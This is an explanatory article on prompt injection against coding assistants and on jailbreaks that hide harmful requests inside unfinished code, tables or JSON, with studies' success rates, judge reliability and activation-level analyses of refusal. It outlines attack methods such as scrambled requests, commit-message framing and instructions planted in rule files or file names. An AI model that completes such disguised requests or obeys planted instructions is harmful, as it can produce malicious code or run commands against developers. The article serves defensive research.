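# Prompts disguised as code or structured data: security risks and mitigations for code completion and coding assistants

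## How a coding assistant turns a project into a prompt

A coding assistant helps people write software by sending text, called a prompt, to a large language model, a neural network trained on prose and code to predict what comes next. Developers type very little of the prompt. The assistant assembles the rest from the project, using sources such as the open file, other files, standing instructions, and the results of commands. Anyone who can change one of these sources can change what the model produces. A structure-based attack relies on the form of a prompt as well as its wording. The attacker might write a request as an unfinished program, a table, a record in JSON (a common text format for structured data), or a forgery of the markers that separate one speaker from another. Coding tools are especially exposed to these attacks because code and structured data are their normal input and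 because many of them can write files and run commands.

### Three kinds of deployment

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in their survey *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, sort the tools into three generations: code completion from 2020, chat from 2022 and agents from 2024. The later generations did not replace the earlier ones. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for VS Code and other editors, now offers all three, so security depends on the mode someone is using rather than on the product's name.

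Inline completion suggests code at the cursor as a developer types, with no conversation. The tool reads the code around the cursor and usually parts of other open files, but it can only produce a short edit. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature, a suggestion changes the file only when the developer explicitly accepts it.

A chat assistant answers questions with prose and code. Its user can attach files, folders or a selected passage and paste in error traces and terminal output, as VS Code's *Add context to chat* explains. Anthropic, the maker of the agent Claude Code, says such assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself".

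A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and continues over many steps. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access the project's files, its version history and a rule file (a project file of standing instructions that loads automatically), and can run any command the developer could run in a terminal. A setting determines how much of this needs a person's approval. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

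The same deception can therefore do more harm through an agent than through a traditional chatbot. A chatbot's harmful output stays on the screen, where the user can reject it, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. An agent may have run the command before the user can reject it.

### A date parser, from keystroke to suggestion

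Suppose a developer is writing a function called `parse_date` in `dates.py`. The comment above it reads, "Accept 5 March 2024 or 2024-03-05. Return None for anything else." The cursor is in the function's empty body. Further down, the file has a finished function that prints dates, and `invoices.py`, which will call `parse_date`, is open in another tab.

According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the extension avoids unnecessary work by first checking whether the developer is typing what an earlier suggestion already showed, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running. It gathers context from the current file, the open files and the workspace and builds a new prompt only if all three checks fail.

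Products differ in what they gather. According to GitLab's *Code Suggestions contextual awareness*, the model always has access to the file's name, its extension, and its content before and after the cursor. GitLab includes open tabs by default but not imported files, and a developer can change both settings. Continue, an open-source assistant, also looks up definitions. According to its *Context selection*, when a developer is typing a function call, the tool adds that function's definition to the prompt. For the date parser, the prompt would therefore likely include the name `dates.py`, the comment and the empty function, the printing function below, and some lines from `invoices.py`.

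Next comes the assembly. The programmer thakkarparth007, in *Copilot Internals*, took apart an early version of Copilot's extension and printed a real prompt from it. Its first line was a comment giving the path of the current file. Then came a passage from a different file, with every line turned into a comment, and after that the code before the cursor. The code after the cursor travelled separately, with about 15% of the space by default, so that the model could fill in the middle instead of merely continuing from the end. To choose the passage, the extension slid a window of up to 60 lines over each candidate file and compared it with the current file by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

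$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Copilot has changed a good deal since then, so the details have probably changed too. But that formula didn't depend on who wrote the neighbouring file. Copilot added passages to the prompt because they resembled the code being edited, and it added them as comments, where developers also write their own requests.

Newer tools mix instructions and code more openly. In *cloud zeta2 prompt*, source code for edit prediction in the Zed editor, the prompt contains a plain English instruction describing the model as a code completion assistant, and markers for the cursor and the region the model may rewrite.

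The model then generates a body for `parse_date`, perhaps a loop that tries date formats one by one. GitHub restricts the model to code edits within a defined window, and adds a system prompt with content rules and a fixed refusal for requests that may break them. In post-processing, VS Code adjusts indentation, style and syntax and decides whether to show one line or several, while GitHub's filters check for offensive content, insecure code and matches with public code. All this has to happen quickly enough for live typing. The suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it.

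### One sequence of tokens

A developer could instead ask an agent to make `parse_date` handle both formats. The agent might run the tests, read the error message, open `dates.py`, edit it and run the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a comment that the agent read at its second step is still in the prompt at its twentieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

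VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven sources for the prompt in each request: built-in system instructions, the developer's customizations (including rule files), the current message, the conversation so far, editor information such as the active file, items the user attached, and tool outputs. An index and search tools find relevant snippets to include instead of the whole project. The agent adds more as it works, so nobody knows in advance exactly which files the model will read.

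Software first converts the prompt's text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation. The model receives the system instructions, the user's request, code, comments and test output as a single sequence of tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next one.

A chat template is a fixed layout that marks which text in the prompt comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In the template OpenAI published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, every message starts with a header that names one of five roles. In descending order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-priority role. The output of the date parser's tests would be another message, labelled with the name of the tool that ran them.

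Roles are a convention that the model has learned, and the convention varies between models. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but mark the user's turn differently. The guide describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Many templates mark boundaries with reserved tokens, which are single vocabulary entries used only for that purpose.

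Roles also leave some distinctions unmarked. In Codex, according to Bolin, the standing "user instructions" that the program collects from several sources enter under the user role, as does the request the developer types. A role applies to a whole message, so when an agent opens `dates.py`, the code, comments and strings all come back as one tool result, with nothing further to mark which text describes the program and which might be meant to steer the model.

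*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can accept the command and the data through separate channels and will never execute the data. Language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", and David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. The roles are still useful, because training can make a model much more likely to obey the system message than a stray sentence in a file. But unlike the database's separation, they don't hold for every input.

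### Refusals, and how researchers count failures

A model's likelihood of refusing a request is also learned. After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting model tends to refuse prompts that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, rather than checking them against a list of forbidden topics. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* that most of this training deals with natural language, while completion tools mostly process code.

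Researchers measure how well such defences work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the studies define success differently. Cheng and colleagues count a success when an evaluator finds that the generated text answers a harmful question. Liu and colleagues planted instructions in rule files and recorded which commands the assistants executed. A rate of 50% would be bad in both studies, but only in the second would it mean that commands had run on somebody's machine.

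The number of tries matters as well. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent because attackers learn from failures, so the risk can be higher. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce results for one injection detector that had reportedly let through fewer than 5% of attacks. When researchers adapted their attacks to that detector, 93% succeeded. The first figure describes a fixed set of attacks and the second an attacker who keeps trying, so both can be right.

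### Two attackers

Two groups of people carry out structure-based attacks, and their victims differ. One group is users who want the model to produce something it would normally refuse to. A prompt that succeeds in this is called a jailbreak. These users control the entire conversation, can take their time arranging and naming the files, and are trying to get around the rules of the company that runs the model.

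The other is an outsider who never uses the assistant. In an indirect prompt injection, this person plants instructions in a source file, a bug report, a web page or other material that the model will read while working for somebody else. The lowest level on Maloyan and Namiot's scale of attackers is someone who can only place content in repositories or publish documentation, and has no access to private code. The victim is the developer who opens the project, usually without having done anything unusual.

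Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks that join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the model's own safety filters, according to the definition preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. An earlier taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST treated jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. His narrower usage is more helpful for coding tools. A jailbreak asks for content that is objectionable whoever wants it, while a planted instruction may ask for something ordinary and be a problem only because the developer didn't ask for it. If a comment in `dates.py` told the assistant to put the word "heron" in every commit message, safety training would give the assistant no reason to refuse,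 since the developer could legitimately have asked for the same thing.

### Why the disguise is hard to spot in code

Code is full of plain language, so a request doesn't easily stand out in it, and makers of coding tools encourage developers to add more. VS Code advises developers to steer inline suggestions with descriptive function names and with comments such as "use recursion", and to keep a good example of the pattern they want open in another file. Each recommendation describes a way that text in a project is meant to influence the model.

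The date parser shows how few cues separate a malicious instruction from ordinary code. "Return None for anything else" and the name `parse_date` are both commands in English. The function's tests will contain strings that imitate what users type, including wrong and silly input, and the error messages will contain sentences such as "Please enter a valid date". A filter that flagged commands in comments would flag most well-documented programs, and one that searched strings for alarming words would block work on security tools or forum moderation software. Rule files are even harder to filter because they consist entirely of instructions to the assistant.

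Even a file's name can carry instructions to the assistant. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor that added file names to the prompt. Instructions hidden in a name could lead the assistant to leak data, and a developer reviewing the file's contents would not have seen them.

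## Harmful requests written as code or data to be completed

Harmful requests in safety training are mostly phrased as questions or commands. In some jailbreaks, the user instead writes the request into an unfinished program, table or diagram and asks the model to fill in the missing parts, which would answer the request. For example, the harmless question "How do I descale a kettle?" could become a program with a function named after the task and an empty list for the steps, or a table with the task in its title and blank cells for materials and method.

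Most researchers have used this disguise to obtain harmful advice, which the model writes as ordinary prose inside a program or table. Others have used it to obtain malicious programs. The difference matters when comparing results, because a model may refuse one kind of request but not the other.

### CodeAttack and its three versions

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an early, simple example of writing a harmful request as code for a model to complete. Its fixed template stored the request in a common data structure. The model had to recover the request and put its answer in an empty structure. The researchers tested the template on eight models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, using all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that many later studies have reused. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on every model.

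That figure takes the best of three versions of the template for each model. The version that kept the request as a single piece of text averaged 51%. Splitting the request into separate words raised the average to 68%, and storing the words in reverse order raised it to 78%. Individual models varied much more. One version of GPT-4 went from 12% to 81% between the first version and the last. Llama 2 7B, a small model, dropped from 88% to 54% at the final step because it had trouble reading the disguised request and tended to mistake the first word for the whole task.

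The programming language also mattered. In a smaller test on 50 of the requests, Claude 2 gave a harmful answer 24% of the time when the program was written in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go.

The 80% figure fairly describes how exposed these models were, because an attacker can try different versions of a prompt until one works. It overestimates how often a single prompt would succeed against most of them.

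### What structure achieves alone

In *StructuralSleight*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested exercises in a wider range of forms than code, which they call uncommon text-organization structures. They define these as structures in which the elements are arranged non-linearly, such as in the branches of a tree, the formatting follows the rules of a specialised notation, and each element is labelled by type. JSON is familiar to programmers, but it is uncommon compared with the plain prose that makes up most training data.

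They put each of the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 structures from four groups and sent the results to six models, for 37,440 queries in all. The requests stayed in plain words inside the structures, so the experiment nearly isolates the effect of the structure. The table gives each group's average success rate on three of the models.

| Group | Structures | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
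|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | tree, graph, data dictionary | 79% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Logical structures | mind map, flowchart, sequence diagram | 71% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Tables | HTML, LaTeX, Markdown | 62% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Code and markup | Python class, JSON, XML | 56% | 9% | 0.6% |

Results could vary widely within the same group. Across all six models, an unfinished Python class averaged about 30%, the highest of the 12, while JSON averaged about 11% and XML less than 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo raises these averages, and without it the Python class falls to 20%, JSON to 2% and XML to 0.3%.

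A data format by itself was a poor disguise for most models even in 2024. Li and colleagues attributed this to the harmful words being visible. The attack succeeded much more often when they also scrambled or re-encoded the words, or hid the exercise in a series of other tasks. On GPT-4o, the best combination succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 38% for the best structure alone. But using every layer at once made the attack less effective on all five models they tested. On Claude 2.0, the best rate fell from 96% to 18%, perhaps because the model could no longer follow the instructions.

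Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeChameleon*, tested an attack that combines scrambling with code. Their fixed template was a program to be completed, containing a request with its words rearranged and code for putting them back in order. The model had to work out the code's output itself, because nothing ran the code. Across seven models and 820 requests from three datasets, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on average.

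On the Llama 2 models, they then compared instructions written as code with similar instructions written as prose. Scrambling the request raised the attack's success rate by 24 percentage points with prose instructions and by 63 with code. Scrambling and code instructions each help an attacker much less without the other. A plausible reason is that a program gives a capable model an exact way to recover a request that no longer looks like a request. The results on Vicuna, a model with weaker coding skills, fit this explanation. The attack succeeded only 65% to 69% of the time there, while three older attacks that search for an effective prompt by trial and error exceeded 90%.

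### Attacks that rewrite the program

A fixed template should be easier to block because it looks much the same every time. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) used a second language model, the attacker, to write a new program for each request. A third model scored the target's answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as success. After a failure, the attacker received the program, the answer and the score and tried again, up to five times.

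The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4o, two Llama models, GPT-5 chat, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 50 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 96.25% of the time overall and 75.5% on the first try. The lowest overall rate for any model was 90%. On 70 requests from HarmBench, another public set, the average was almost the same, but the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 74%.

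Retries raised the success rate less than they would have if every request had the same 75.5% chance on each independent try. In that case, about 94% would have succeeded within two tries and 99.9% within five, but the actual figures were 88% and 96%. The requests that failed at first were harder than the rest, and the attacking model's chance to learn from its mistakes didn't make up for the difference.

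Liang and colleagues also ran ten earlier attacks on the same models. CodeAttack averaged only 28%, and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. This looks like evidence that fixed templates age while adaptive attacks keep working, but other results from the same comparison contradict that:

| Attack | How it works | Average on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | fixed code template | 28% |
| EquaCode | fixed template mixing equations and code | 78% |
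| CodeChameleon | fixed code template with scrambling | 85% |
| PAIR | a model revises prompts in prose | 34% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | a model revises prompts in prose | 37% |
| CodeMimicry | a model revises programs | 96% |

CodeChameleon is as old as CodeAttack and also uses a fixed template, yet it succeeded 85% of the time. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are adaptive and had the same attacking model and five-try limit as CodeMimicry, but did far worse. CodeChameleon's success rate is also higher than CodeMimicry's on the first try. If the fixed templates had one try each, as is usual, much of CodeMimicry's lead over CodeChameleon comes from retries.

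CodeAttack's decline is also hard to interpret. The original study and the rerun used different models, judges and numbers of requests, and the choice of version alone changed the original study's average by 27 points. Developers may well have trained their models against this template or similar ones. Someone testing a coding assistant can therefore infer little about other templates from the failure of one old one.

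The choice of programming language made almost no difference to CodeMimicry's success rate. On Llama 3.3 70B, programs in Python, Julia, Go and Java all succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. But rates this close to 100% left little room to detect a difference like the one Ren and colleagues found on Claude 2.

### Requests for malicious programs

AdvBench contains many requests for harmful advice or text, but users of a coding assistant may be more interested in software. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied requests for malicious programs. Their attack, CodeJailbreaker, gives the model an innocent instruction to change some code and states the malicious purpose only in the commit message, the note in which a developer explains a change.

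One study tested seven models on RMCBench, a set of 282 requests for malicious code in three kinds of task. Text-to-code requests describe a whole program, function-completion requests give the first line of a function, and block-completion requests give a program with a gap in it. The study counted the answers that weren't refusals and, separately, how many of those contained code that matched the malicious purpose.

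| Task | Requests | Plain request: not refused | Plain request: matched | CodeJailbreaker: not refused | CodeJailbreaker: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | 182 | 49% | 43% | 79% | 65% |
| Function completion | 36 | 75% | 64% | 92% | 83% |
| Block completion | 64 | 96% | 75% | 98% | 79% |

The disguise helped most where the plain request was an ordinary description in prose. It hardly mattered in block completion, since the models almost never refused to fill a gap in a malicious program even when the request was explicit. Block completion is the most like inline completion of the three tasks, although the researchers sent the requests directly to the models rather than through an editor.

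"Not refused" is a looser measure of success than "matched", and some of the answers it counted as successes were programs with an empty function where the malicious code should have been. Another, supposedly a Trojan horse, only opened the computer's calculator or text editor.

The attack was weaker on the two models that specialise in code. In text-to-code tasks, CodeLlama 13B failed to refuse 45% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder 7B 68%, compared with 81% to 93% for the five general models. The plain request succeeded slightly more often than the disguised one on CodeLlama. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the developers gave these models special safety training. But both models are small, and together they produced 97 of the 113 empty programs. A model may return an empty program because it is refusing without saying so, or because it can't write the program.

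Other evidence makes it doubtful that specialising in code protects a model. In the CodeAttack study, the simplest version of the template worked 93% of the time on CodeLlama 70B and 40% of the time on Llama 2 70B, the general model it was built from. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) mention their unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information, but their refusal rates for writing the corresponding programs were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

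### What counts as a success

All these percentages depend on who or what decides that an attack has worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition of the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, $K$ is the number of tries allowed, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a successful answer. A request counts as a success if $J$ returns 1 for any of its answers.

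The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests. Translating requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% with a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Of 50 final answers they read from one model, 31 were the request translated back into English. The empty functions from the RMCBench tests are similar, since they contain neither a refusal nor an answer.

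Repeated tries can produce successes without any attack. The same researchers sent Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase-matching judge, and half did according to the stricter one. A study that tries a disguised request many times should therefore try the undisguised request just as many times, so that its results show how much the disguise contributed.

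*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges with human labels. One of its two datasets contains 330 GPT-4o mini answers to eight attacks, including the code attacks CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, and leaves out all refusals. Human labelers judged only 73 of these answers (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. A judge that looked only for refusals would have marked all 330 as successful. The best of the six judges agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. For another, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, only 65% of the answers it marked as successful were also labeled successful by humans.

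This casts some doubt on the original CodeChameleon result. Lv and colleagues had GPT-4 count an answer as a success if it neither refused nor steered the user in a direction consistent with OpenAI's policy, so an answer could count without being useful. But a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the attack still scored 85% in the CodeMimicry comparison, where the judge scored how harmful and relevant each answer was and only top scores counted.

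Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one specialised classifier and three general chat models on 596 answers labelled by humans. The classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The chat models were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If half of a jailbreak's answers were harmful, then at these error rates the classifier would report a success rate of about 58%, and the worst chat model would report 3% or 4%.

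Gao then added harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful text, which reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. Code attacks create this problem without any added framing, because the harmful part of the answer sits among class definitions and helper functions. Ren and colleagues extracted the content from the program before GPT-4 judged it, and reported 95% agreement with a majority vote of human reviewers. Li and colleagues built a deliberately difficult set of 520 answers in unusual structures. GPT-3.5 Turbo with a standard judging prompt agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, while GPT-4o with an improved prompt and an extraction step agreed 87.5% of the time.

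Errors of this size can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

CodeMimicry's judge was GPT-5 chat, which agreed with four human experts about 90% of the time. However, the experts labelled 300 answers from an earlier dataset, so the agreement rate doesn't establish how well the judge handles harmful text inside programs. GPT-5 chat was also one of the eight models under attack, so it graded its own answers.

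The number of requests also limits precision. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, and if they were a random sample, a result of 90% would be compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. They aren't a random sample, because earlier researchers picked them from AdvBench to avoid near-duplicates. Many studies have reused this subset, and an attack that works on it might do better or worse on requests that haven't been used for testing.

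Larger collections don't all measure the same thing. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of prompts, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. None reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of how far the people or models labelling refusals agreed beyond chance. Many sets also mix requests for runnable malicious code with requests for knowledge about security. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) argues that a refusal rate for such a mixture measures "an unknown construct", and offers 1,554 prompts with separate labels for the two kinds. The coding models in Young and Moody's own test treated the two kinds so differently that a model's score on a mixed set could change considerably with the proportions alone.

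Liang and colleagues extracted the Python programs from their successful attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. On average, 97.1% were valid and ran successfully, so the models were not mostly producing gibberish. This doesn't show that the programs do any harm. A program that stores a list of instructions as text and prints it will run, and so will a version of `parse_date` that returns None for every date. Somebody has to test a malicious program's effects to find out whether it works, and harmful advice has to be read by somebody who knows the subject to find out whether it is any good.

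The "matched" figures for CodeJailbreaker come closer, because they concern the code's purpose. But a language model again judged the code by reading it, and nobody ran the programs. The model's judgments agreed with the researchers' on 86 of 91 sampled answers.

### The models of late 2026

The newest models tested in these attack studies date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable success rate for requests disguised as unfinished code on the leading models of late 2026.

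Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 for malicious use of coding agents, as reported in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it. In tests related to cybersecurity in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic ran the same kind of evaluations for Claude Opus 5. The Sonnet comparison doesn't separate plain requests from disguised ones, so it doesn't show whether writing a request as code still helps an attacker.

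Older results may not apply to some newer products, which behave differently. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis found that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place on about 8% of the tester's tasks. Refusing a whole subject might also stop disguised requests, if the product can still recognise the subject. Testers will need to record which model gave each answer, or they may attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

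## Why safety training misses requests in code

A model that refuses a harmful question will sometimes answer it when it is written into an unfinished program. Most explanations start from two ideas that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is mismatched generalization, in which a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. The model learns to read code, tables and many encodings from its initial training data, which is much broader than its safety training. The second is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes it impossible to do all three.

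Either idea could explain the attacks in code. An unfinished program may look unlike anything the model learned to refuse, or the instruction to finish it may outweigh the tendency to refuse. Developers could largely solve the problem by adding code to the safety training if only the first is true, but they would need to do more if the second is also true.

### Testing the two ideas

Wei and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model answered only 3% when asked plainly. To test mismatched generalization, they used Base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, but only 9% when the answer could be in plain English. It was more vulnerable than the older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand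 the encoding.

To test competing objectives, the researchers left the requests in plain English and told GPT-4 to avoid the wording typical of refusals. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests, and none when they reversed the instructions. An unfamiliar format can't explain that difference.

Wei and colleagues listed JSON output among the formats that safety training might not cover. One of their attacks used JSON examples and succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, which suggests that developers can close some of these gaps. But the researchers couldn't see either model's training data, so they had to infer what it lacked.

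Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *HARC*, because they did the training themselves. They further trained two small open models on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless conversations, and measured how often four attacks succeeded before and after.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
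| PAIR (rewording) | 47% | 5% | 75% | 16% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 66% | 4% | 73% | 28% |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 25% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| CodeAttack (code completion) | 35% | 46% | 42% | 51% |

The extra training carried over to all three attacks in prose, but not to the one in code. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the apparent rise for CodeAttack may be noise. Even so, mismatched generalization predicts this difference between prose and code, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned a general rule against helping with harmful requests.

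Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better, reducing CodeAttack's success rate to 16% on the Llama model, though only to 40% on the Qwen model. After this training, the Llama model also refused 49% of harmless requests that sound dangerous on one test, up from 11%. Size alone didn't help, as CodeAttack succeeded 69% of the time on the 70B version of Llama 3.1 with no extra training, about twice its rate on the 8B version.

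### The refusal direction

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. They can treat each layer's list of activations for a token as a point in a space with many dimensions. A refusal direction is a direction in that space associated with refusing.

Liang and colleagues looked for one in Llama 3 8B using their CodeMimicry attack. They collected 50 attack programs that the model had completed, 50 that it had refused, and 50 harmless unfinished programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in a similar style. For each program, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. If $\mu_l$ is the mean of a group's activations at layer $l$, the refusal direction is the difference between two means, scaled to length 1:

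$$v_l = \frac{\mu_l(\text{refused}) - \mu_l(\text{benign})}{\lVert \mu_l(\text{refused}) - \mu_l(\text{benign}) \rVert}$$

The projection of any group $D$ measures how far its mean lies along that direction:

$$S_l(D) = \mu_l(D) \cdot v_l$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, averaging (2, 1) for refused attacks and (−1, −3) for benign code. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The mean projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 for refused attacks and −3.0 for benign code. If successful attacks averaged (1, −4), their projection would be −2.6, very close to that of benign code.

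Real activations followed this pattern. Refused attacks, successful attacks and harmless programs overlapped in the earlier layers. From layer 16 onwards, the refused attacks formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones stayed near the harmless programs. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, with the largest gap in its final layers.

The researchers defined the refusal direction by the difference between refused attacks and benign code, so the refused attacks had to score higher. The position of the successful attacks is more informative because the definition didn't determine it. But a projection leaves out everything at right angles to the chosen direction. In the example, successful attacks are about 2.2 units away from benign code, but only 0.4 units along the refusal direction. A model might therefore distinguish the two groups clearly in some other way.

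Liang and colleagues next changed the activations while the model was running, which is called steering. They added a multiple of a second direction to the original activations $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, \frac{\mu_l(\text{refused}) - \mu_l(\text{successful})}{\lVert \mu_l(\text{refused}) - \mu_l(\text{successful}) \rVert}$$

The paper describes this vector as pointing from refusal towards successful attacks, but its formula gives the opposite direction, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing. In the two-dimensional example, an $\alpha$ of 3 would move the successful attacks' projection from −2.6 to about 0.1, more than halfway to the refused attacks' projection.

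As the formula predicts, the model refused more of the attacks that had succeeded as $\alpha$ increased, especially when the researchers steered near layer 16. Steering could also make it complete programs it had refused, which by this formula should require a negative $\alpha$. On the 70B model, steering worked best near layer 40. These activations therefore have a causal effect on refusals, but the experiment doesn't explain why some programs fail to produce these activations.

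### Whether the model recognises the request

A successful attack might look like harmless code in a model's activations because the model doesn't recognise the harmful request, or only because the model is about to answer both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. In three open models, activations at the last token of the user's text grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, they grouped requests mainly by whether the model would refuse.

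To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that this direction affects the wording of the response but not the model's assessment of harm. Some of the jailbreaks they examined weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. None of those attacks used code, but they show that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

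CodeMimicry's measurements come from the last token, where the refusal signal dominates, so they can't show which of the two happened. Chua and colleagues measured both the refusal and harmfulness signals for CodeAttack. It suppressed both, and its prompts clustered with harmless ones. Prompts that gave the model a rule-breaking persona suppressed only the refusal signal. PAIR's reworded requests suppressed only the harmfulness signal and still succeeded, so the refusal signal can't determine the outcome alone.

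Both signals recovered to some extent while the model was writing its answer. For the two prose attacks, they became about as strong as for openly harmful requests. For CodeAttack, they were weaker, though still distinguishable from those for harmless text. This may partly reflect where the researchers measured them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm grow as a harmful answer gets longer, but are clear only when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and are much weaker in the answer's ordinary tokens.

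Chua and colleagues then trained the Llama model to activate the two signals together on harmful requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. They suggest that the code prompts contained too little of either signal for the training to strengthen. At least for this attack and this small model, much of the problem seems to be that the model fails to recognise the request.

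GPT-4o completed 90% of the CodeMimicry attacks when it was the target, but only 12% succeeded when Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a separate checker. With the same checker, between 4% and 14% of attacks succeeded against the other seven models. GPT-4o could evidently recognise most of these requests when asked to look for them. The test included only attacks, however, so a checker that also blocked many ordinary programs would have scored well too.

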